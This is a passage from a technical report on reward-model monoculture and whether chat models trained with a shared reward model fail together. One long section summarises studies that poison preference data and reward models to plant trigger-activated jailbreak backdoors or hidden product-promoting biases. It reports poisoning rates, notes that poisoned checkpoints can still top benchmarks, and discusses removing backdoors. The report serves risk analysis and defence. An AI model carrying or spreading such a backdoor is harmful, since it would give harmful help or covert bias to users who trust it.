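Pairs of models that differed more in this sense shared fewer failures. After controlling for capability and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the least different pairs and 0.086 for the most different. When Tieman and Markou sorted the same pairs by similarity of meaning, excess agreement was nearly the same for the most similar pairs (0.141) and the least similar (0.139). The similarity that Jiang and colleagues found is therefore a poor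 guide to which models will fail together.

The association is modest. It was negative on all ten sets of questions, but the interval excluded zero on only four. It also depends on the scrambling step, because greater uncorrected distance was weakly associated with more shared failure instead of less. A shared reward model is only one of several things that could make two models' answers compress well together.

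### Five explanations

At least five causes could produce these similarities.

Most developers pretrain their models on large amounts of the same public text. If this alone explained the models' shared failures, base models would be as alike as the chat models that developers make from them.

Developers also reuse public collections of example answers to fine-tune their models, as the Apertus developers did with EuroBlocks. The similarities this causes between models should appear during supervised fine-tuning, as Olmo's age bias did.

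As models become more accurate, they agree more often because more of their answers are right, and their remaining errors fall increasingly on the same hard questions.

Many developers train their models to imitate a more capable one, using answers it wrote or preferences it supplied. Two developers can imitate the same model without sharing any training examples.

If a shared reward model causes the similarities, they should appear when developers select or reinforce answers. Two models from different companies with different base models should also become more alike if they share a reward checkpoint.

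| Study | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bone and colleagues | Pretraining alone, as the cause of the increase after post-training; later preference optimization, as the cause of Olmo's age bias | Fine-tuning data, accuracy, imitation and a shared reward, as causes of the general rise in agreement |
| Kim and colleagues | A common company or architecture as the full explanation | All five |
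| Wu and colleagues | None of the five, since they studied variety within each model | All five |
| Jiang and colleagues | None of the five | All five |
| Ross and colleagues | None of the five | All five, with accuracy the best supported |
| Spiro | Leaked answers, since the correlation survives without the suspect questions | All five |
| Tieman and Markou | Accuracy alone, as the reason why models that write alike fail together | The other four |

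A shared reward model is thus consistent with nearly all of the evidence, but the evidence can also be explained without one. The Olmo results are evidence against a shared reward model being the source of one specific bias in one model. The similarity among proprietary models suggests that other causes can be strong enough to make models similar without a shared reward model.

More statistical controls may not show which explanation is right, because the explanations overlap. A good reward model may make several chat models more accurate, which may in turn make their errors more alike. Controlling for accuracy would then remove part of the reward model's effect. The explanations also overlap if developers use one large model both to write example answers and to judge the results, because imitation and the shared reward then have the same source.

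Researchers also cannot simply group released models by reward model checkpoint, because only two of the five documented cases, SmolLM2 and EuroLLM-9B, share an exact checkpoint, and they differ in size, languages and almost everything else.

### A crossed experiment

Researchers could isolate the effect of the reward model by training every base model with every reward model. Four base models, four reward models and three random seeds per combination would require 48 training runs. All the base models would first be fine-tuned with supervision on the same examples. Every run would then use the same prompts and optimiser, and stop at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Using the same KL penalty coefficient β would not be enough, because reward models use different scales.

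The choice of reward models needs some care. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that reward models trained on the same preference data varied considerably in performance when only the base model changed.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) describes a similar effect within one model family. Reward models that started from Llama 8B Instruct did better than those that started from other versions of the same model, and those that started from the base version did worst. Four downloaded reward models would differ in base model, starting checkpoint and data, so comparing them couldn't show which difference mattered.

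It would be better to train four new reward models, one for each combination of two base models and two sets of preference data. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* already does half of this by training different base models on the same small dataset. Comparing all four would show whether shared failures depend on the reward model's data, its base model or both.

The four reward models should also be about equally good. The researchers should judge this by the quality of the chat models trained with them, because *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) confirms that accuracy on preference tests is a poor guide.

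After training, they would give all 48 chat models the same prompts and have people mark each answer as good or bad, or at least check an automated judge's marks. For base models $a$ and $b$, trained with reward models $r$ and $s$, the excess overlap is

$$E_{ar,bs} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_{i,ar}F_{i,bs} - f_{ar}f_{bs}$$

With $F$ and $f$ defined as before, this is the difference between the observed and expected rates of joint failure used in the homogenization ratio.

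The 48 models form 1,128 pairs:

| Base model | Reward model | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 48 |
| Same | Different | 216 |
| Different | Same | 216 |
| Different | Different | 648 |

The effect of sharing a reward model is the average excess overlap in the third row minus the average in the fourth. Both rows contain every combination of two base models in the same proportion, so the subtraction cancels the difficulty of the prompts and whatever the base models have in common from pretraining and fine-tuning. If the averages were 4 and 3 percentage points (invented figures), sharing the reward model would account for a quarter of the excess overlap in the third row, and the other causes would account for the rest.

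Subtracting the expected overlap matters because one reward model may be worse than another. Suppose chat models trained with one reward model fail 10% of prompts, those trained with another fail 20%, and all failures are independent. Two chat models would fail the same prompt 2.5% of the time on average if they shared a reward model, and 2% of the time if they didn't. Without the subtraction, this difference would look like an effect of sharing a reward model.

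With only four reward models, the experiment would be less precise than the number of pairs suggests. Researchers should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole models, as Tieman and Markou did, and add reward models before they add prompts. They could also train another set of chat models on answers from one stronger model, without a reward model, to compare the effect of imitation with that of a shared reward.

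The experiment could be run with less compute by skipping reinforcement learning. Researchers could sample 16 answers to each prompt from each base model after fine-tuning, select the answer each reward model scores highest, and compare the failures among the selected answers. This would measure the effect of sharing a reward model in best-of-*n*, but not in training. Much of the work needed to measure the effect in training may already be done. Shang and colleagues trained four policies and used 13 reward models, so if they kept the answers, the main task left is to mark them prompt by prompt.

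## What happens when a shared reward model is faulty or poisoned

Nobody has measured how much sharing a reward model increases the chance that chat models fail together, but arithmetic can show how one faulty checkpoint would change the risk. Suppose there are 20 chat models, each reward checkpoint has a 5% chance of a serious fault, and a fault passes to every chat model trained with that checkpoint. The last assumption is too strong, because transmission depends on the training settings and on what each chat model already tends to say, but it keeps the comparison simple.

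### The same average, in rarer and larger failures

If 20 developers each train a chat model with a separate reward model checkpoint, and each checkpoint has a 5% chance of being faulty or poisoned, the expected number of affected chat models is 20 × 0.05 = 1. If all 20 developers share one checkpoint, the expected number is still 1, but there is a 5% chance that all 20 models are affected and a 95% chance that none are. Sharing therefore makes failures rarer but much larger, without changing the average number of affected models.

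Suppose 20 chat models are each trained with a reward model checkpoint that has a 5% chance of being faulty. If the checkpoints are separate and their faults are independent, the chance that at least one chat model is affected is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The chance that all 20 are affected is $0.05^{20}$, which is less than one in a trillion trillion. If all 20 share one checkpoint, both chances are 5%.

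Most real arrangements would lie somewhere between these extremes. Let $K$ be the number of chat models, $s_i$ the share trained with checkpoint $i$, and $B_i$ a variable that is 1 if checkpoint $i$ is faulty (with probability $p$) and 0 if it is sound. The number of affected models is

$$X = \sum_i K s_i B_i$$

The shares add up to 1, so the mean of $X$ is $pK$ however the developers are spread out. Each $B_i$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, and multiplying it by $Ks_i$ multiplies its variance by $K^2s_i^2$. If the faults are independent, the variances add:

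$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = p(1-p)K^2\sum_i s_i^2 = p(1-p)K^2C$$

Here $C$ is the concentration index. The table applies the formula to three arrangements, including the earlier hypothetical one in which 12 chat models depend on one checkpoint, 4 on a second and 4 on a third.

| Arrangement | $C$ | Mean | Variance | At least 1 affected | At least 12 affected | All 20 affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
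| 20 separate checkpoints | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 64% | Negligible | Negligible |
| Three checkpoints (12, 4, 4) | 0.44 | 1 | 8.36 | 14% | 5% | 0.0125% |
| One shared checkpoint | 1 | 1 | 19 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Using the two smaller checkpoints in the middle row almost removes the risk that every model fails, but the risk that 12 models fail at once is as high as with a single checkpoint.

If a fault passes into each chat model only half the time, independently, the mean number of affected models falls to 0.5 in every arrangement. A failure of all 20 models becomes extremely unlikely even with one shared checkpoint, but the chance that at least five are affected is still almost 5%, compared with about 0.01% for separate checkpoints.

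The formula also assumes that faults in different checkpoints are independent. If a fault comes from preference data or a base model, the shares should be counted by dataset or base model instead. The ten leading reward models discussed earlier had an index of 0.10 by checkpoint and 0.52 by base model family. If each had trained one chat model, faults shared within a family would produce about five times the variance calculated by checkpoint.

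### When the size of a failure matters

If each person uses only one chat model and the harm is the number of bad answers, the extra variance adds no harm on average. It matters more when people rely on one model to make up for another's failure.

A user may have three chat models to choose from, each with a 5% chance of having the fault. If the models use separate checkpoints, the chance that all three have it is $0.05^3$, or 0.0125%. If they share a checkpoint, the chance is 5%, which is 400 times as high.

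The same problem arises when one model checks another's work. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts a formula from earlier research on software reliability. If $b$ is the probability that one model makes a certain error and $t$ is the probability that the checker misses it, the probability that the error gets through is

$$P_{\text{esc}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

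Ghanem averages over tasks, but the formula also works when averaging over whether the reward checkpoint is faulty. As an invented example, suppose a chat model makes an error 1% of the time if its checkpoint is sound and 50% of the time if it is faulty, while a checker misses the error 10% of the time with a sound checkpoint and 90% with a faulty one. With a 5% chance of a fault, the average error rate is 3.45% and the average miss rate is 14%. If the two models depend on separate checkpoints, the covariance is zero and about 0.5% of answers contain an error that the checker misses. If they share a checkpoint, the figure is about 2.3%, nearly five times as high, although neither model is worse on average.

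Researchers have measured correlated errors between pairs of models, but Ghanem still treats it as a hypothesis that models from one source fail together when they write, defend and test the same software.

Sharing a reward model can be safer when one faulty chat model is enough to cause harm. For example, a person who wants help with a crime needs only one model that will give it. The chance that at least one of the 20 models has this fault is 64% if the developers use separate checkpoints and 5% if they all share one.

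### Attackers can choose the most popular checkpoint

The average stays the same only if a popular checkpoint is no more likely to be faulty than an obscure one. That is a reasonable first assumption about accidents, but not about poisoning, because an attacker can choose the target. One successful attack affects a single chat model if each of the 20 has its own checkpoint, up to 12 in the middle arrangement, and all 20 if they share one. Concentration then raises the expected harm as well as the variance, unless the shared checkpoint is about 20 times as hard to corrupt as a separate one.

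The motive could be commercial. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, suggest that marketing teams might want language models to praise their products and criticize competing ones. An attacker might not need access to a company's systems. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that some post-training data is public, and that attackers could also game the "thumbs up" ratings companies collect from users.

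*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) reports that 98,436 of 109,211 models (90.1%) descend from 161 base models, which is some evidence of how far a single base model can reach. No comparable figure exists for reward models, which influence a chat model even though it does not descend from them.

### Whether poison reaches the chat model

Corrupting a reward model is much easier than corrupting the chat models trained with it. Rando and Tramèr (2023) showed this in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, an early experiment with Llama 2 models. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger, in this case a word meant to make the chat model comply with any harmful request. They added the word to some prompts in a public preference dataset and swapped the chosen and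 rejected answers.

Poisoning 0.5% of the data cut the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from about 73% to 43%. It took more poisoned data to put the backdoor in the chat models, generally about 5%, or roughly 2,100 conversations. At 3%, the attack failed after one pass of reinforcement learning but worked after two. It also worked at 3% when Rando and Tramèr limited it to a single harmful topic.

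Policies of both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters became vulnerable at the same 5% poisoning rate when trained with 7-billion-parameter reward models. This is a small example of the same poison reaching two chat models, though both came from one family and started from similar fine-tuning.

Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light without any trigger in the prompt. They added poisoned pairs equal to 1% to 5% of the preference data and put poisoned answers into the fine-tuning data. They then trained an 11-billion-parameter policy in three rounds, each time on the answers that the reward model scored highest out of 32.

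An attack counted as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted increased over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the final answers. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In ten of the twelve attacks with a positive message, the final model gave the wanted mention on at least 95% of prompts. Negative messages were harder to spread, and five of those attacks ended with a rate of 3% or less.

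Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean policy already made the attacker's desired mention more than 5.3% of the time. The evidence for that threshold is weak, because the success of every attack above it doesn't show that attacks below it must fail, and the researchers never trained a policy with only the reward model poisoned. If a policy makes the mention 2% of the time, at least one of 32 answers will contain it on about 48% of prompts, so a reward model that always preferred it could still have a large effect.

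The most relevant recent study, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested poisoning at different training stages, separately and together. The attack, tested on Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, again aimed to make a trigger unlock harmful answers. Poisoning 5% of the pairs used to train the reward model had almost no effect on the chat model by itself. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in the fine-tuning data also had almost no effect when clean preference training followed. Poisoning both made the attack succeed on the larger models, but not on the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B.

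It is unclear which model produced the result for the reward model alone. A caption attributes the comparison to Qwen3 1.7B, but the text describes that model as fully resistant. But a separate test on Llama 3 8B supports the same conclusion. When the researchers gave the two stages different triggers and poisoned 3% of the reward model's pairs, the reward model's trigger barely changed the answers.

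DPO was much more vulnerable. Poisoning 2% of the pairs made the trigger work every time, without any help from the fine-tuning data, and poisoning 1.5% made it work 92.8% of the time. A developer who downloads a poisoned preference dataset and trains on it directly may therefore be in more danger than one who downloads a reward model trained on the same data.

| Study | What the researchers poisoned | Effect on the chat model |
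|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 5% of preference data | The trigger worked in both model sizes |
| Rando and Tramèr | 3% of preference data | Failed after one pass of training, worked after two |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1–5% of preference data, plus 2–5% of fine-tuning data | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 5% of the reward model's pairs | Almost none |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 5% of the reward model's pairs, plus 2% of refusal examples | Succeeded on larger models, failed on the smallest |
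| Sanderson and colleagues | 2% of DPO pairs | 100% success |

The success of the combined attack fits the earlier point that a policy can learn only from answers it samples. Poisoned fine-tuning makes the policy occasionally give harmful answers, which the poisoned reward model then rewards. Rando and Tramèr state that their attack works with clean fine-tuning data, so the two studies conflict on whether poisoned fine-tuning data is necessary.

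The choice of prompts may matter even more for a shared checkpoint. In both studies of triggers, the researchers reused the poisoned prompts for reinforcement learning, so the trigger appeared during the policy's own training. A developer who downloads a reward model normally supplies different prompts. If the trigger never appears in them, the policy is never rewarded for responding to it, and the backdoor probably wouldn't transfer from the reward model to the policy. A general preference, such as favoring one company's products, needs no trigger and could affect responses to ordinary prompts in every chat model trained with the checkpoint. It is therefore the more serious threat to developers who share a checkpoint, but none of these experiments trained chat models from several families with the same poisoned reward model.

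Developers who share fine-tuning data as well as a reward model lose some of this protection, because one attacker could poison both. Replacing the reward model with automatically checked rewards removes the preference data an attacker could poison, but other attacks remain possible. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned training data can plant a backdoor during this kind of reinforcement learning.

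### Whether popularity makes faults easier to find

A popular checkpoint also attracts more people who might notice a fault. Suppose 20 auditors each have an independent 20% chance of finding a fault in a checkpoint before anyone trains with it. If they all examine the same checkpoint, the chance that they all miss the fault is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%. If each examines a different checkpoint, each fault has an 80% chance of being missed. Audits would then reduce the expected number of affected chat models from 1 to about 0.01 with a shared checkpoint, but only to 0.8 with separate ones.

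This is a strong argument for sharing, but only if the auditors use different methods. If all 20 run the same benchmark, they will all find the fault or all miss it, and the expected number is 0.8 whether or not they share a reward model.

Reward models are usually benchmarked by their accuracy on ordinary preference pairs, which is a poor test for poisoning. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, a reward model trained with 0.5% poisoned data scored 74.5% on clean prompts, compared with 73.1% for the unpoisoned model. Baumgärtner and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs, and their poisoned answers closely resembled good ones. A poisoned checkpoint could therefore top a leaderboard, and many developers could adopt it because of its rank.

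Looking inside the reward model may work better. *SAFER* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features, to study how reward models judge safety. It uses those features to choose which preference pairs to clean. It can also use them to find a few pairs whose corruption would do the most damage, so the method could help attackers too.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that bias may be easier to find in one algorithm than in many, because a single algorithm's ranking directly determines who gets hired. With many algorithms, the result depends on how their rankings interact and which firm hires first, so the source of a bias is harder to trace. This argument is weaker for chat models, since a bad answer could also come from pretraining or fine-tuning data. Auditors can avoid this problem by testing a public reward checkpoint on its own.

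Even after someone finds a fault in a reward model, developers may also keep using it because they haven't heard about the fault. In 2024, the Skywork developers reported a probable rating bias in ArmoRM. The 2025 technical reports on SmolLM2 and EuroLLM-9B describe using ArmoRM to filter data. The filtering may have predated the Skywork report, and the bias may not have mattered for the data, but ArmoRM's publisher had no list of users to warn.

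*AI Integrity* recommends digital signatures and checksums to guard against an attacker who replaces a model's genuine weights with poisoned ones. They let a developer confirm that a downloaded checkpoint is the one its publisher released, but a checkpoint trained on poisoned data before release would also pass this check.

### Gaming a single target

Another objection to monoculture is that a single algorithm gives everyone the same target to exploit. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a 2020 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which a candidate can either game one test or become better at the job. Gaming raises the score on that test only, while real improvement raises the score on every test by a smaller amount. If gaming adds 6 points and improvement adds 2, a candidate who faces a single test does better by gaming it.

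Hedden and Raghavan argue that this doesn't always count against monoculture. With many different tests, a candidate can still pick one firm and game its test, which might give a better chance of a job than improving slightly on every test. They add that a monoculture could use the average of many tests. With five tests, gaming one would add only 1.2 points to the average, so real improvement would help the candidate more.

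Their reply works well for a policy in training. A policy usually faces one reward model whether or not other developers use the same one, so separate reward models don't make each policy less likely to exploit its own. They only make it more likely that different policies will exploit different mistakes. (Averaging several reward models is a form of ensemble, which the report takes up later.)

The objection is stronger when applied to outsiders who write material that reward models will score, such as answers in public datasets. A company that wanted developers to select answers praising its products would need those answers to score highly on every reward model in use. If most developers used the same public checkpoint, the company could test its answers against that one alone.

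### Repairing chat models after the fault is found

The argument about software monoculture is older than Birman and Schneider's 2009 article. Ghanem cites a 2003 paper in which Geer and colleagues made it about operating systems. In a well-known example of one fault disabling many machines, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers at almost the same time in July 2024. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

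Those computers worked normally again once the faulty file was gone. Correcting, replacing or deleting a faulty reward model does not repair a chat model already trained with it, because the developer used the reward model's scores to adjust the chat model's weights. The exception is best-of-*n*, which improves as soon as the operator installs a better reward model.

How much work a repair takes depends on where the reward model entered training. The Rufus-Air developers used theirs only in the last of eight stages, so if they kept the weights from the seventh, they would only have to repeat one stage. The SmolLM2 developers would have to filter their conversations again and repeat training from fine-tuning onwards. Redoing the data and training would not be enough for EuroLLM-22B, because its developers released a dataset that contains answers selected using the reward model, and the Apertus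 developers have since trained on part of it.

Someone would first have to find all the affected models. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that developers adopt bills of materials for models, similar to the component lists that software companies publish. If these included every reward model and preference dataset used, a publisher who discovered a fault in one could identify the affected chat models.

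A repair that takes less compute is to train the existing chat model a little more, but experiments on removing backdoors give mixed results. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 50 to 100 examples of safe behaviour were enough to greatly weaken, but not completely remove, a backdoor in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor introduced by fine-tuning but doesn't remove it. However, when they added a round of clean DPO before training with the poisoned reward model, the backdoor mostly did not return, so the repair may last longer than they suggest.

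*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes experiments that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then put the models through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. DPO left the backdoor's success rate essentially unchanged, and reinforcement learning sometimes lowered it modestly. Larger models kept the backdoor better than smaller ones.

One likely reason for the difference is the content of the later training. In the two studies where the backdoor weakened, the researchers trained the models on safe answers to harmful requests, which directly opposed the behavior the trigger was meant to produce. The later training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* appears to have taught command-line skills without targeting the backdoor. If so, developers can probably repair a known fault with little effort, but can't count on further training to remove an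 unidentified one. None of these experiments tested removing a fault that came from a reward model alone.

New releases will replace some affected models without any deliberate repair. Apertus 1.5, for example, no longer used the Skywork reward model that the first version used. But nobody can recall the older weights from people who downloaded them, and some of those people may have built other models on top. In the data behind *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, 42.8% of the models used as a base were themselves fine-tuned from an earlier model. Repairing one chat model therefore doesn't remove the fault from any models that others have already built from it.

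## Why developers choose the same reward model and when all lose by it

Developers who know how hard it is to repair a chat model may still have good reasons to share a reward model. The most obvious is that anyone can download a Skywork reward model for free, while a team building its own would have to collect preference data, train the model and test it.

A small team that trained its own reward model would probably also get a worse one, because it could afford only a smaller network and less preference data, both of which worsened overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A popular checkpoint also has benchmark scores, whereas a new private reward model has no track record, although a high rank doesn't guarantee a good chat model.

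Sharing a reward model also makes results easier to compare. Researchers comparing optimisers keep the reward model fixed, as in the experiment that trained Gemma and Qwen policies with one Skywork checkpoint. This probably matters more to researchers than to companies selling products.

A shared reward model is cheaper and more accurate for a developer, regardless of what others choose. It also makes results easier to compare, and this benefit grows as more developers share the model. But sensible individual choices can leave all developers worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen in hiring.

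### The theorem about two firms

In the two-firm model, each firm first chooses between its private ranking, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, and the more accurate shared algorithm. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its chosen ranking who is still available.

The theorem has two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position.** Take two independent, equally accurate rankings, $\pi$ and $\sigma$, that put different candidates first. On average, the first candidate on $\pi$ must still be better than the second: $\mathbb{E}[\pi_1 - \pi_2 \mid \pi_1 \neq \sigma_1] > 0$. This can fail, because the disagreement is itself evidence against $\pi$'s first choice.
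- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second must get a better candidate, on average, when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

The preference for the first position is equivalent to a preference for independence. The firm that hires second does better with an independent ranking than with the one its rival just used, if both are equally accurate.

When both conditions hold, then however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that each firm does better by adopting, whatever the other firm does. Adopting this algorithm is therefore a dominant strategy, even though both firms would do better if both kept their private rankings.

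When an algorithm is exactly as accurate as the private rankings, a firm whose rival uses it would rather stay private, because of the preference for independence. At some higher level of accuracy, that firm does equally well with either ranking. But it would do better still if both firms used private rankings, because of the preference for weaker competition. A slightly more accurate algorithm then makes each firm strictly prefer it, even though both would still be better off with private rankings.

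### Three candidates

Suppose the candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, the probability of a ranking is proportional to $\phi^d$, where $d$ is the number of pairs in the wrong order. A smaller $\phi$ means a more accurate ranking. With $\phi = 0.5$, the six possible rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking, by candidates' value | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability | Value of the top two |
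|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 8/21 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 4/21 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 4/21 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 2/21 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 2/21 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1/21 | 3 |

Two firms that share one ranking hire its top two candidates, whose combined value averages 93/21, or about 4.43. The first hire contributes 2.43 of this and the second 2.00.

If the firms use independent rankings, the first hire is still worth 2.43. The value of the second depends on whom the first firm took. It took the best candidate with probability 12/21, the middle one with probability 6/21 and the worst with probability 3/21. The second firm's expected hire in these cases is worth 1.67, 2.52 and 2.67, so the average is

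$$\tfrac{12}{21}(1.67) + \tfrac{6}{21}(2.52) + \tfrac{3}{21}(2.67) \approx 2.05$$

The total is about 4.48. Perfect rankings would give 5 and random ones 4.

This example shows the value of independence when all rankings are equally accurate, but it is not yet the paradox. Neither firm would join its rival on a shared ranking that is no better than its own. Suppose instead that the shared ranking has $\phi = 0.46$, so that it puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a private one. A firm's expected hire is then worth:

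| | Rival uses a private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a private ranking | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 2.277 | 2.236 |

The shared ranking is better in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 2.236 each. If both had kept their private rankings, they would have got 2.241 each.

With these candidates, the loss arises only if the shared ranking puts the best one first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time, and it is always below half a percent. If the shared ranking is less accurate than that, a firm whose rival uses it will keep its own private ranking. If it is more accurate, sharing leaves both firms better off.

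The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 when all share a ranking and would get 0.552 with private rankings. In another example, with normally distributed errors, the loss is about 4%.

The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other models of error don't. With 15 candidates and errors from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme errors than a normal distribution, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival. In the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to longer lists, independence has no value, so a firm always does best with the most accurate ranking. But the Bradley-Terry formula describes how raters' choices vary, and a trained reward model's errors need not follow the same pattern, so this result doesn't show that sharing a Bradley-Terry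 reward model is harmless.

### Applying the theorem to chat models

The theorem assumes that only one firm can hire each candidate, and this is the premise that fits chat models worst. If both firms in the example could hire the same person, each would take its first choice, worth 2.43 with a private ranking and 2.47 with the shared one. Sharing would be better for both, and the paradox would disappear. Developers of chat models are in much the same position, since one model giving a good answer doesn't prevent another from giving it too, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

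The same difference also removes a reason for chat-model developers to stay independent. A hiring firm whose rival uses the algorithm will stay independent unless the algorithm is noticeably better. A chat-model developer may download a reward model that is only slightly more accurate than its own, or even slightly less accurate if it saves enough money. Chat-model developers should therefore converge more easily than employers.

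The theorem also assumes that private rankings have independent errors. But private reward models may well share a base model or preference data, which would correlate their errors. A developer who downloads a shared checkpoint would then give up less independence than the theorem assumes.

Another assumption is that the algorithm is equally accurate for every firm. Razin and colleagues found that different policies got the best results from different reward models. A developer who picks the top reward model on a benchmark may therefore do worse than with another one, even if no one else uses it. Better testing could prevent this ordinary mistake.

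Finally, the firms in the theorem bear the loss themselves. But if sharing a reward model makes chat models fail together, the harm falls mostly on users, and developers may never notice it.

### When a second opinion is worth less

In the earlier example of three chat models, a better shared reward model helped people who used one model but hurt those who tried all three. Whether sharing does more harm than good overall depends on how many people try more than one. Suppose two developers' chat models each fail 12% of prompts with private reward models and 10% with a shared one. (These numbers are also invented.)

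With private reward models and independent failures, users who try both chat models get no good answer to $0.12^2$, or 1.44%, of prompts. If sharing a reward model makes both chat models fail on exactly the same prompts, these users get no good answer to 10% of prompts. Across all users, sharing leaves more prompts without a good answer if over 19% of users would try both chat models.

Complete overlap is the worst case. If the shared reward model instead made both chat models fail on 3% of prompts, three times the rate expected by chance, sharing would do more harm than good only if over 56% of users tried both models. Nobody has measured the real overlap, so it isn't clear which figure is closer to the truth.

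Unlike the loss in the hiring paradox, this loss can be large and doesn't require the shared reward model's accuracy to fall in a narrow range. But it depends on people comparing models, and those people could also favor a developer whose model is different.

### Competition as a source of variety

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studied how far competition makes content more varied. The competitors in his model are people, such as writers or marketers, who use an AI tool to produce content. They can change their prompts and settings to get more or less varied output, but they can't make the tool produce a lower-ranked output more often than a higher-ranked one. Each producer earns less when others produce the same thing.

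In his simplest example, two producers use the same tool, and each makes one of two types of content, worth 3 and 2. If both make the same type, they split its value. A producer with no competitor would always make the type worth 3. With two producers, the outcome is stable (neither gains by changing strategy alone) when each makes that type 80% of the time. If both must follow the same strategy, society does best when each makes it 60% of the time.

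If society counts the value of each type only once, however many producers make it, the expected total is 3.00 when both producers always choose the more valuable type, 3.60 in the stable outcome and 3.80 at the optimum. Competition therefore achieves 0.60 of the possible gain of 0.80, or three quarters.

Raghavan proved the pattern more generally. Variety increases with more competitors or a heavier penalty for duplication, but it stays below the level that would be best for society. He also had language models play Scattergories, a word game in which a valid answer scores only if nobody else gives it. The best model depended on the strength of the competition. A benchmark that scores one answer at a time would not show this, so a developer who relied on it could choose a reward model that makes the chat model less useful to people who need original answers.

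These competitors use AI tools rather than develop them, so the results apply only indirectly to shared reward models. A producer who wants to stand out can switch tools, and Raghavan's experiments suggest that switching changes the output much more than rewording the prompt does. If developers train several tools with the same reward model, the tools may rank answers more similarly, and switching would then help less. The developers would also find it harder to persuade customers that their tools differ.

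Raghavan suggests that demand from such producers may push developers to make more varied models. This seems plausible for slogans, stories and images, but that demand is less likely to help people who ask factual or medical questions, because they lose nothing if others get the same correct answer.

### Many firms with independent errors

Independent judgement can be far more valuable with many firms than with two. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large market with more applicants than jobs. Every firm wants the same kind of applicant but sees only an estimate of each applicant's true value. Each firm makes an offer to anyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. Under monoculture, all firms see the same estimate, while under polyculture each firm's estimate has its own independent error.

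An applicant needs only one offer, so under polyculture, who gets a job depends on each applicant's highest estimate. Suppose Alice is better than Bob by 0.3 and errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a single estimate, Bob beats Alice about 25% of the time. If ten firms assess both, Bob's highest estimate can beat Alice's only if all ten of her errors are below 0.7, which has a probability of $0.7^{10}$, or less than 3%.

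Peng and Garg proved that under polyculture, firms come to hire only the best applicants as the number of firms grows, even if each firm's own estimates are poor. Under monoculture, adding firms makes no difference. But applicants have some reason to prefer monoculture, because everyone who is hired gets a job at their favourite firm.

The proof requires that very large errors be rare. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by the same researchers showing that when such errors are common enough, polyculture with many firms amounts to choosing applicants at random.

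It also requires the errors to be independent, and Hedden and Raghavan consider this implausible for people and algorithms alike. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates, for example, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. The effect on the theorem is easy to work out. Suppose firm $f$'s estimate of an applicant worth $v$ is

$$v + S + X_f$$

where $S$ is an error that all firms make about that applicant and $X_f$ is the firm's own. Taking the highest estimate across many firms makes the effect of $X_f$ nearly the same for everyone, so it no longer changes who gets a job. But $S$ remains, however many firms there are. If $S$ is most of the error, polyculture is hardly better than monoculture.

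For reward models, the error $S$ might come from a common base model or from preference pairs that ArmoRM ranked. It would remain even if many developers used separate checkpoints.

In the job market, limited places and a common cutoff turn separate estimates into one good selection. Nothing does this automatically for chat models. The nearest equivalent is a user who collects answers from several models and can recognize the best one. Users who can't judge the answers get much less from the variety.

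### A limit on the loss when firms choose freely

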